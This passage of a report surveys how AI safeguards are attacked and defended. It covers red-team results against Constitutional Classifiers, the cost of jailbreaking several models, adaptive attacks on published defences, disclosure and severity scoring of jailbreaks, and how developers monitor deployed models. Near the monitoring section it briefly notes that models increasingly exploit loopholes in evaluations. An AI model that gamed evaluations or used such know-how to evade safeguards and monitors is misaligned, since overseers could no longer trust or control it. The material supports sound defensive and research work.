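Layers can share a weakness when one company builds them all. A developer may train its model and its classifiers on similar examples, or write one list of forbidden topics for every layer, so that any omission from the list affects them all. A classifier may also be weaker than the model it protects and fail to interpret a conversation that the model handles easily. This is another reason for testers to attack the complete system as well as each part.

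### Four thousand hours against Claude

Anthropic ran the best-documented test of a layered system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes input and output classifiers built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed, such as explaining school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Language models wrote example conversations based on these rules, and the team trained the classifiers on them. The team can cover a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples.

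The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because one lucky answer is of limited use to a novice who wants to make a weapon. A novice needs help with many steps and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them try again after learning which of their answers had scored well enough. It estimated that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 per cent range of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on hours the testers reported themselves.

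The testers submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When Anthropic required the same detail as an unprotected model, the most successful tester answered six questions across all of their reports. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it. Anthropic did not count this against the classifiers, although a real attacker could have exploited the error.

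Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a random sample of prompts from the exercise.

| Safeguards in place | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. Refusal training did little against these prompts, which people had written to defeat it. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the successful attacks that got past the input classifier, so the two did not always fail together. To tell whether their failures were independent, a reader would also need to know how often the output classifier catches attacks on its own.

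Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success would not help an attacker much. If someone has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, their chance of getting one at all ten steps is only 0.6 per cent. The researchers offer this kind of calculation as an illustration, and it too assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker could also look up the missing steps elsewhere or ask another company's model.

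A more serious problem is that the system in this test was unusable, because it would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary requests to Claude. The team then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. This version blocked more than 95 per cent of a large set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Claude without the classifiers. But those attempts came from an automated test, and the version that had withstood thousands of hours of human effort was the earlier, unusable one.

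### A cheaper system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to close that gap in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The earlier output classifier read Claude's answers without the questions, and some harmful answers look innocent on their own. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. This was more robust but cost 50 per cent more to run.

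To reduce the computation needed, the researchers split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens all conversations and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. It passed on about 5.5 per cent of real traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

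Red-teamers tried to get each of the four systems to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
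| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the flaws in the previous generation were universal jailbreaks, which took testers an average of 27 hours each to find. Testers found one universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Testers in Anthropic's programme found none for the other two systems, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the last. However, expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

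The savings in computing are large and clear, but the evidence that the last system is more robust is weaker. If it had been as easy to break as the previous generation, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The four systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way. The results do support the more modest claim that a system few customers notice can resist skilled attackers for many hours.

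When the second stage checks only the conversations that the first stage flags, an attacker needs to fool only one stage, so the two do not act as separate layers of defence. Anthropic compensates by making the first stage very sensitive, and it flags about 110 times as many conversations as the system finally refuses.

The probe helped with the problem of shared weaknesses. Its scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it used less compute. The researchers had trained all of the detectors on similar data, so these results suggest that adding a different kind of detector can give more protection than adding another of the same kind.

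### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the effort needed had risen sharply in some cases. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Its expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times the effort.

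This progress was uneven. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. Bengio and colleagues note that developers had concentrated on biology after tests in 2025 could not rule out that several new models would help novices make biological weapons. Biological misuse may also be easier to block because the category has few legitimate uses, so developers have fewer harmless requests to avoid blocking.

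More capable models were not much harder to break. Across the models in a public contest, scores on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much effort developers put into their safeguards.

More recent results concern hacking. In spring 2026, the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The institute then found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in each round of pre-release testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's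 account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI blocked the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

The attack took six hours for hacking requests in 2026 and seven hours for biology requests in 2025. Because the requests were different, the shorter time does not show that safeguards got worse. Each figure also comes from one skilled team attacking one system, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

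### Why engineers count the cost

Security engineers seldom expect a defence to be perfect, so they ask how much time, money and skill an attacker needs to defeat it. Safes are rated on the same principle, by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools. A burglar could open any of them eventually, but most burglars have only a few hours.

Making a language model more expensive and time-consuming to attack deters people who have little money or patience. It also gives the developer more opportunities to notice repeated attempts when it reviews records of use. Delaying attackers also gives governments and companies time to prepare, for example by repairing software before criminals can get a model to attack it. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and malicious people being able to use it in practice.

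Timm and colleagues, at the research non-profit FAR.AI, tried to estimate this cost in dollars. In July 2026 they tested four leading models with 1,500 jailbreaks, assembled from 67 mostly public components. A computer chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer chose the other 500. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemistry or hacking. They then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one by random search.

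| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The last two figures are statistical lower limits, because the search found nothing. The differences still matter for a threat model. An amateur with $1,000, the lowest level on the attacker scale SaferAI used, could afford to break the first two models but not the last two. A criminal gang with $1 million might be able to afford to break all four.

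The automatic judge in this test missed about 24 per cent of real successes and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of failures, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high. But the team did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. This matters because some jailbreaks make a model less capable, which gives the attacker more wrong answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on earlier classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. Developers cannot rely on this effect, since Timm and colleagues cite research in which it disappeared as models improved.

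### When the price misleads

An estimate of cost usually describes what the first person spends to find a jailbreak. Once that person shares it, everyone else can use it at almost no cost until the developer fixes the flaw. If finding a jailbreak costs $14,000 and 1,000 people split the bill, each pays $14. The UK AI Security Institute's ten-minute figure was low because somebody else had already done the work. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that anyone could find the components of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching online.

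Hours of expert time also stop being a good measure of an attack's effort when the search is automated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that an automated search had defeated Constitutional Classifiers, against which human red teamers had fully succeeded only once in more than 3,700 hours. An attacker with such a tool needs computing power and accounts more than skill, and can leave it running overnight. Developers therefore need to estimate how many requests and accounts an attack uses, as well as how many hours it takes.

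Releasing a model's weights publicly removes most of the effort of attacking it. Someone who downloads the model can switch off its classifiers and easily reverse its refusal training, and the developer cannot ban that person or repair their copy. Davies estimated that such models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. That comparison probably understates the problem, because someone with their own copy only has to remove the safeguards once.

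Even a strong safeguard on one model may only send attackers to another. If two models are equally good at helping with an attack, and one costs $58 to break and the other more than $14,000, attackers need to spend only $58. The stronger safeguard still has value when the model it protects is more capable than the alternatives, but only until a poorly protected model catches up.

### Attackers who know the defence

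A safeguard can also look hard to defeat because nobody has attacked it properly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences used added prompt instructions, training on known attacks, filters or hidden checks. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program.

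Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated. An automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time in the subset of cases where the researchers compared it with the participants.

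Cryptographic engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how the system works. Anyone who tests a defence should likewise explain it to the attackers and give them time to design an attack around it. Nasr and colleagues suggest that inventors start by trying to break their own defences, since they are often best placed to find the weak points. Fixed lists of attacks remain useful as a minimum standard, because a defence that fails against old attacks is clearly inadequate. FAR.AI uses its own list this way and says that a pass does not certify a model as secure.

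FAR.AI, for example, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 using a fixed set of attacks that left out methods that adapt to the target. The UK AI Security Institute found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before release. The results do not contradict each other, because OpenAI had blocked the reported attacks by the time FAR.AI ran its test. But a reader who saw only FAR.AI's result might think the model was much harder for a determined team to break than it was.

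Developers can reply that Nasr and colleagues did not test full deployed systems. They tested the defences one at a time, and most were research projects, though Google sells at least one, Model Armor. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and they deliberately did not study how hard it was to break. When they attacked filters, their search program also had access to the filter's confidence in each decision, which a company would normally hide from its customers. A real product combines several safeguards, and its owner can ban accounts and repair flaws.

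This is a good reply on the effort an attack takes, since the best-protected commercial systems have taken experts hours to break, and some attackers would give up or get caught in that time. It is weaker on whether layers can keep a determined attacker out. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, and the UK AI Security Institute has broken complete commercial systems from several developers.

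## How flaws are disclosed, ranked and repaired

Outsiders find many of the ways to get past a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaks, and a developer can fix only the ones it hears about. Makers of ordinary software learn of flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes it later on an agreed schedule. AI developers have adopted parts of this procedure, but almost every step of it suits jailbreaks poorly.

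### A software flaw, from report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious file can make a chatbot's desktop app run an attacker's code. OpenAI (2025) describes how it would handle such a flaw in its CVE assignment policy. The researcher reports the flaw privately, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within three business days. Its security team then tries to confirm the flaw and judges how serious it is. Both sides keep the details confidential while engineers work on a fix, because a criminal who learned of the flaw could use it against customers.

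After confirming the flaw, OpenAI often reserves a number for it in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which NVIDIA describes as the global standard for cataloguing software flaws. The researcher, the company and its customers can use the number to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The number stays private until publication.

The flaw usually also gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage that would cause. When the fix is ready, OpenAI agrees on a publication date with the researcher, then publishes the entry and credits the researcher on request. Customers remove the flaw by installing the update.

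Some flaws affect several companies' products. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports of such flaws, arranged fixes with the affected companies and then published advisories (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). This arrangement prevents any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

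### The same steps for a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a way of phrasing requests that gets weapon advice from four companies' chatbots must first work out whom to tell. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and refers people to other channels. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI left jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes.

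Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and asks people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons let a user flag a single bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reports. Barton-Cooper emailed that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

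When a jailbreak works on models from four companies, there is no agreement on who should handle it. The researcher has to contact each company separately, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement with the first company may not be free to warn the other three.

Chatbot flaws are also harder to confirm. A chatbot's answers vary, so a company that tries the prompt once may see a refusal and close the case. To reproduce the result, its engineers need to know which model, version and mode the researcher used, and whether they used the website, the API or another company's product. Of these details, most reporting forms include only the model's name.

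The person reporting a flaw and the model's developer may disagree about whether an answer matters, even when both have seen it. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

A jailbreak that elicits dangerous advice will probably not get a CVE number, because CVE's rules require a vulnerability to break a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison has not leaked anyone's data and still runs normally. NVIDIA argues that it is usually wrong to assign CVE numbers to individual models, because the real vulnerabilities lie in the software that loads them. This argument is good for a model file that runs malicious code when opened, but much weaker for dangerous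 advice, because no repair to the surrounding software would remove the information from the model.

### Weaknesses that nobody can remove

In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every adversarial prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. The proof does not show how hard the remaining prompts are to find, so safeguards could still take experts months to defeat. But it does mean that others will remain after a developer repairs one jailbreak, whereas a programmer can fix a software bug completely.

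Sinha and colleagues propose a way to record such weaknesses. Software engineers already use two catalogues of flaws. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists kinds of mistake, such as failing to check what a user types into a form. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists particular cases, such as one version of a program that fails to check it. Under the proposal, an unfixable weakness in AI would count as a class, like a CWE entry, and each working attack would be a separate vulnerability that a developer can repair and mark as repaired.

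Vulnerability catalogues already cover some flaws in software built around models. CWE has an entry for products that mix outside text into their prompts in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing it from the developer's instructions. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 CVE entries under it, including one that the software company GitLab fixed in October 2026. For jailbreaks of the models themselves, the closest equivalent is AVID's database, which assigns its own numbers both to flaws with a CVE entry and to jailbreaks without one. One entry covers a jailbreak, disguised as an urgent health question, that affects several models.

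It is hard to decide what should count as one entry in a catalogue of jailbreaks. If every wording had its own entry, an attacker could use a paraphrasing program to add thousands within hours. But no developer could ever mark an entry as repaired if it covered all jailbreaks that use fiction. A usable catalogue would probably need one entry for each technique, listing the models and versions it worked on and how often it worked.

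Sinha and colleagues compare these weaknesses to Spectre, a class of processor flaws with no general patch. Manufacturers patch the known exploits where they can, make new attacks harder and rely on other layers of defence. AI developers do roughly the same. The fixes also have similar drawbacks, because patches for Spectre can slow a computer down and stricter filters block more harmless requests.

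The comparison between jailbreaks and Spectre works less well for individual cases. Each variant of Spectre exploits a particular mechanism in particular chips, so engineers can list the affected chips and check whether a patch works. A jailbreak may work on one version of a model and fail on the next for reasons nobody understands. Almost anyone can also look for a new jailbreak by rewording a prompt, whereas finding a new variant of Spectre takes expert knowledge of processors.

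Sinha and colleagues also compare AI with the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic across the internet and is insecure but too widely used to replace. They think AI has not yet reached that point, so companies can still design products that stay safe when the model fails.

### Attempts to score severity

A company with fifty reported jailbreaks has to decide which to repair first. People who manage software flaws have found that CVSS, the obvious model for such a ranking, misleads them when they use it alone. The score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research in which repairing flaws in order of CVSS score was no better than choosing them at random.

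Two newer systems are meant to fill these gaps. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. SSVC is a decision tree that takes an organisation's circumstances into account. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has adopted SSVC for federal agencies in place of deadlines based on CVSS.

In summer 2026 Anthropic published a four-part draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

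| Part of the score | High when | Low when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of hacking task | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

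The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it.

A jailbreak's severity rating depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell then would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Publishing a jailbreak can also raise its score by making it easier to discover. Ratings that change over time make sense for deciding what to repair today, but comparing scores from different years requires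 checking what changed.

Resilient Cyber points out that the draft also does not account for what the model can do where it is installed. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

Several other scales compete with this one. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, weighs how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects and how easily an attacker can adapt it to a new purpose. OWASP is developing AIVSS, a broader system that also covers poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating in November 2026 based on capability gain, scope and ease of use.

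Who scores a jailbreak may matter more than which scale they use. Developers now grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules, and a high grade embarrasses them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish the rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would give the scale to a neutral body and suggests OWASP's AIVSS project, whose founding members include the newsletter's author. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level offers some protection, but the company still chooses the four scores that determine the level.

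### Repair and retest

In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of a flaw led Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

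Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. It had an interest in that conclusion, but other laboratories with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

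Anthropic repaired the flaw anyway by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

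Developers can repair a filter quickly because they don't have to retrain the main model. An engineer can take a few examples of a reported jailbreak, have a language model write many variations, add harmless requests in a similar style and retrain the filter on all of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite such methods to dispute Google's claim that repairs need long-term effort, because some of these methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

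A filter may learn to recognise a jailbreak's wording instead of the trick behind it. If the reported jailbreak disguises a request as a scene from a play, a badly trained filter might block harmless requests from drama students and still miss the same request disguised as a court transcript. The developer has fixed very little if a jailbreak that worked 60 per cent of the time before the repair now works 1 per cent of the time in its original wording but 45 per cent of the time in new disguises.

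A good retest would repeat the original prompt many times and also disguise the request in ways the engineers did not use in training, preferably with prompts written by somebody else. It would include harmless requests to measure how many the repair wrongly blocks. Anthropic's figure of 99 per cent applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence about whatever a determined attacker would try next, as the repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 suggest. Developers also need to keep old jailbreaks and rerun them on every new version, because a later change to the model or the filter can undo a repair.

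### Bounties and their conditions

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top payment to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI and Anthropic also run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best-documented of these programmes is still Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers.

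To join the weapons bounties, applicants must be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, conditions that software researchers rarely used to accept. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings, and Anthropic's covers even flaws the company has already repaired, unless it consents to their release. The older custom in software was for the finder to keep a flaw quiet for a few months and then publish it.

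A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another's model. This gives companies a reason for some secrecy, but it is also the best reason to let the researcher tell the other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret, while allowing researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix, and to warn governments and other affected developers at any time.

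Anthropic's newer programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is close to this. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the export controls, and would like the same terms for weapons-related jailbreaks.

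Bounties can also attract too many reports. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A developer that opened a paid jailbreak programme to everyone might face the same problem, with the added work of testing each prompt many times.

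### Legal protection

Finding a jailbreak usually requires asking for things the developer's terms forbid, so the developer could close the researcher's account or take legal action. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. These promises often cover only security flaws, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may not know whether the promise applies.

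Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state bills on advanced AI and found that none includes a safe harbour for security research done with an AI model's help. The bills regulate developers, but they could still affect researchers. Michigan's, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious developer might respond by blocking legitimate security testing as well.

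A company's promise also cannot protect a researcher from criminal law. In many places it is illegal to possess sexual images of children, including artificial ones, for any purpose. Someone who discovers that an image generator produces them could commit a crime by saving the images or attaching them to a report. Few reporting forms include a warning about this.

Developers face legal risks too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' dangers because the record could later help people sue it for negligence. This would give a company a reason to leave reports unanswered, but an overworked safety team would explain the lack of a reply equally well.

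### What reporting forms leave out

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and others described AI flaw reporting as neither streamlined nor interoperable, and argued that the definition of a flaw should include more than security problems. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems in detail, from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, government bodies such as CISA, and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

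The 12 reporting systems differed widely, and only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS had 53. Some systems accepted only reports of security vulnerabilities, and others only reports of harm that had already happened. Only two included a question about whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who sort incoming reports consider this essential for deciding what to handle first. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

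Researchers asked for short forms, but the organisations that receive reports asked for more detail. Longpre and colleagues tried to satisfy both with a form, also called FLARE-AI, that has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Some questions appear only if earlier answers make them relevant. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the answer to the last is yes, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.

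The form then produces a machine-readable file. The reporter can keep it or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once, so the researcher with the four-chatbot jailbreak would fill in only one form. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which reduces the risk that someone steals a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as adding "unknown" as an answer. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it does not oblige companies to read the reports they receive.

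### New institutions or old ones

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would take reports all year, grade them by one set of rules, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and let the researcher publish after a limited period. Participating developers would pay for the researchers' rewards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so he knows the problem first-hand and also works in a field that the clearinghouse would expand.

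The argument for a separate body is strongest for weapons. Someone has to judge whether a chatbot's instructions for making a pathogen would work, and store those instructions securely. A centre that handles software flaws has little reason to employ virologists who could make that judgement. CVE's definition of a vulnerability also leaves out most jailbreaks, and the system is already under strain from flaws AI found in ordinary software. The CVE Program (2026) recorded at a forum in July 2026 that growing numbers of reports were adding work at every stage from sorting to repair.

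Sinha and colleagues prefer to extend the existing institutions, which already have procedures, staff and the trust of many companies. They expect this to be faster and cheaper than building new ones. If there were separate centres for AI flaws, a researcher whose attack combined a model's flaw with an ordinary software flaw would have to decide which part to report where. The existing institutions are also adapting. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* proposes a special role for AI companies that discover software flaws faster than the usual process can handle them.

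The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave take CERT/CC as their model and FLARE-AI already routes reports into CERT/CC's process. A single intake point that passes reports to specialists would meet most of the objections. Somebody would still have to decide which flaws need advance warning to the developer. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the AI evaluator Transluce gives developers advance notice of ordinary security flaws and the most serious jailbreaks, including universal ones. It handles most other bad model behaviour separately, partly to stay free to publish research that puts pressure on developers.

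### Counting disclosed flaws

A published entry for a confirmed flaw shows that the flaw existed in a certain version, that someone reported it and that the developer accepted the report. If the entry includes a retest, it is also evidence that a particular attack became less likely to work. The entry does not show that anyone was harmed, which incident reports cover.

The number of entries is a much weaker guide to how safe a product is. OpenAI generally assigns no CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, where its models run, so its CVE count could stay low even if those servers had many flaws. Agreements that forbid publication keep other findings out of the record. Google and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, yet in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* their models were by far the cheapest to break. A high count can be just as misleading, since it may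 come from a generous bounty or from many people reporting the same flaw.

A developer could estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search independently. Suppose the first finds 20 jailbreak techniques, the second finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's techniques. If it also found a quarter of all techniques, there are about 60. The two teams have found 30 of them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. The estimate also depends on which jailbreaks count as the same, and the catalogues do not yet have a rule for that.

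## Monitoring models in use

Developers learn from bounties and reporting forms about flaws that somebody chose to report. A criminal with a working jailbreak has no reason to report it, so developers also monitor their models by collecting and examining records of use to detect harm or misuse. Monitoring matters more as tests before release become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the public has the model. Monitoring covers real users with real aims, but only a tiny fraction of their conversations are harmful.

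### What developers watch

Some misuse is visible in a single exchange, such as a request for help making a toxin, but some can be seen only by looking at an account over weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find ways round European export controls. Most of the work was price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, each of which looked ordinary on its own.

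When a model works as an agent, its actions matter more than the conversation. A request to "tidy up the server" isn't suspicious, but the agent may run harmful commands to carry it out. The developer therefore needs to log the agent's commands and any changes to its task or permissions.

Developers also need to monitor their own use of their models. Their staff often work with unreleased versions, and agents inside the company may have access to its code and computers. An employee could misuse that access, or an agent could do something nobody asked for.

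*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compared what 11 developers disclose about monitoring in their safety frameworks and related policies. Seven explicitly described monitoring users, and six described monitoring the model's output. Only the entry for Magic, a small developer, mentioned automated detection for the company's own use of its models. These documents are an incomplete guide to practice. The comparison found no mention of user monitoring at Anthropic, although Anthropic regularly investigates and bans accounts, and OpenAI has separately published a description of how it monitors its internal coding agents.

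### How an alert reaches a person

Large developers usually monitor in several steps. Fast classifiers screen requests and answers while the user waits, as part of the layered safeguards described in section 5. Slower classifiers then examine the flagged exchanges with more computing power, since nobody is waiting for the result. Other programs periodically search stored logs for patterns that the fast classifiers cannot detect. Finally, people triage the alerts by discarding false alarms, judging how serious the rest are and sending them to the right team.

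Suppose a user asks a chatbot to scan a company's network for weak points, and the fast classifier flags the request. The slower one checks the whole conversation and finds no sign that the company agreed to a test. A search of the logs shows that six other accounts sent the same request about other companies. A reviewer who saw only the first request might have assumed the user was a security consultant, but the requests from all seven accounts justify an investigation.

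This resembles the work of a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computers around the clock. Software collects records from every machine and raises alerts. Junior analysts sort the alerts, and senior analysts investigate those that remain. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists similar steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt and strengthen. The company gets leads from its detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public sources.

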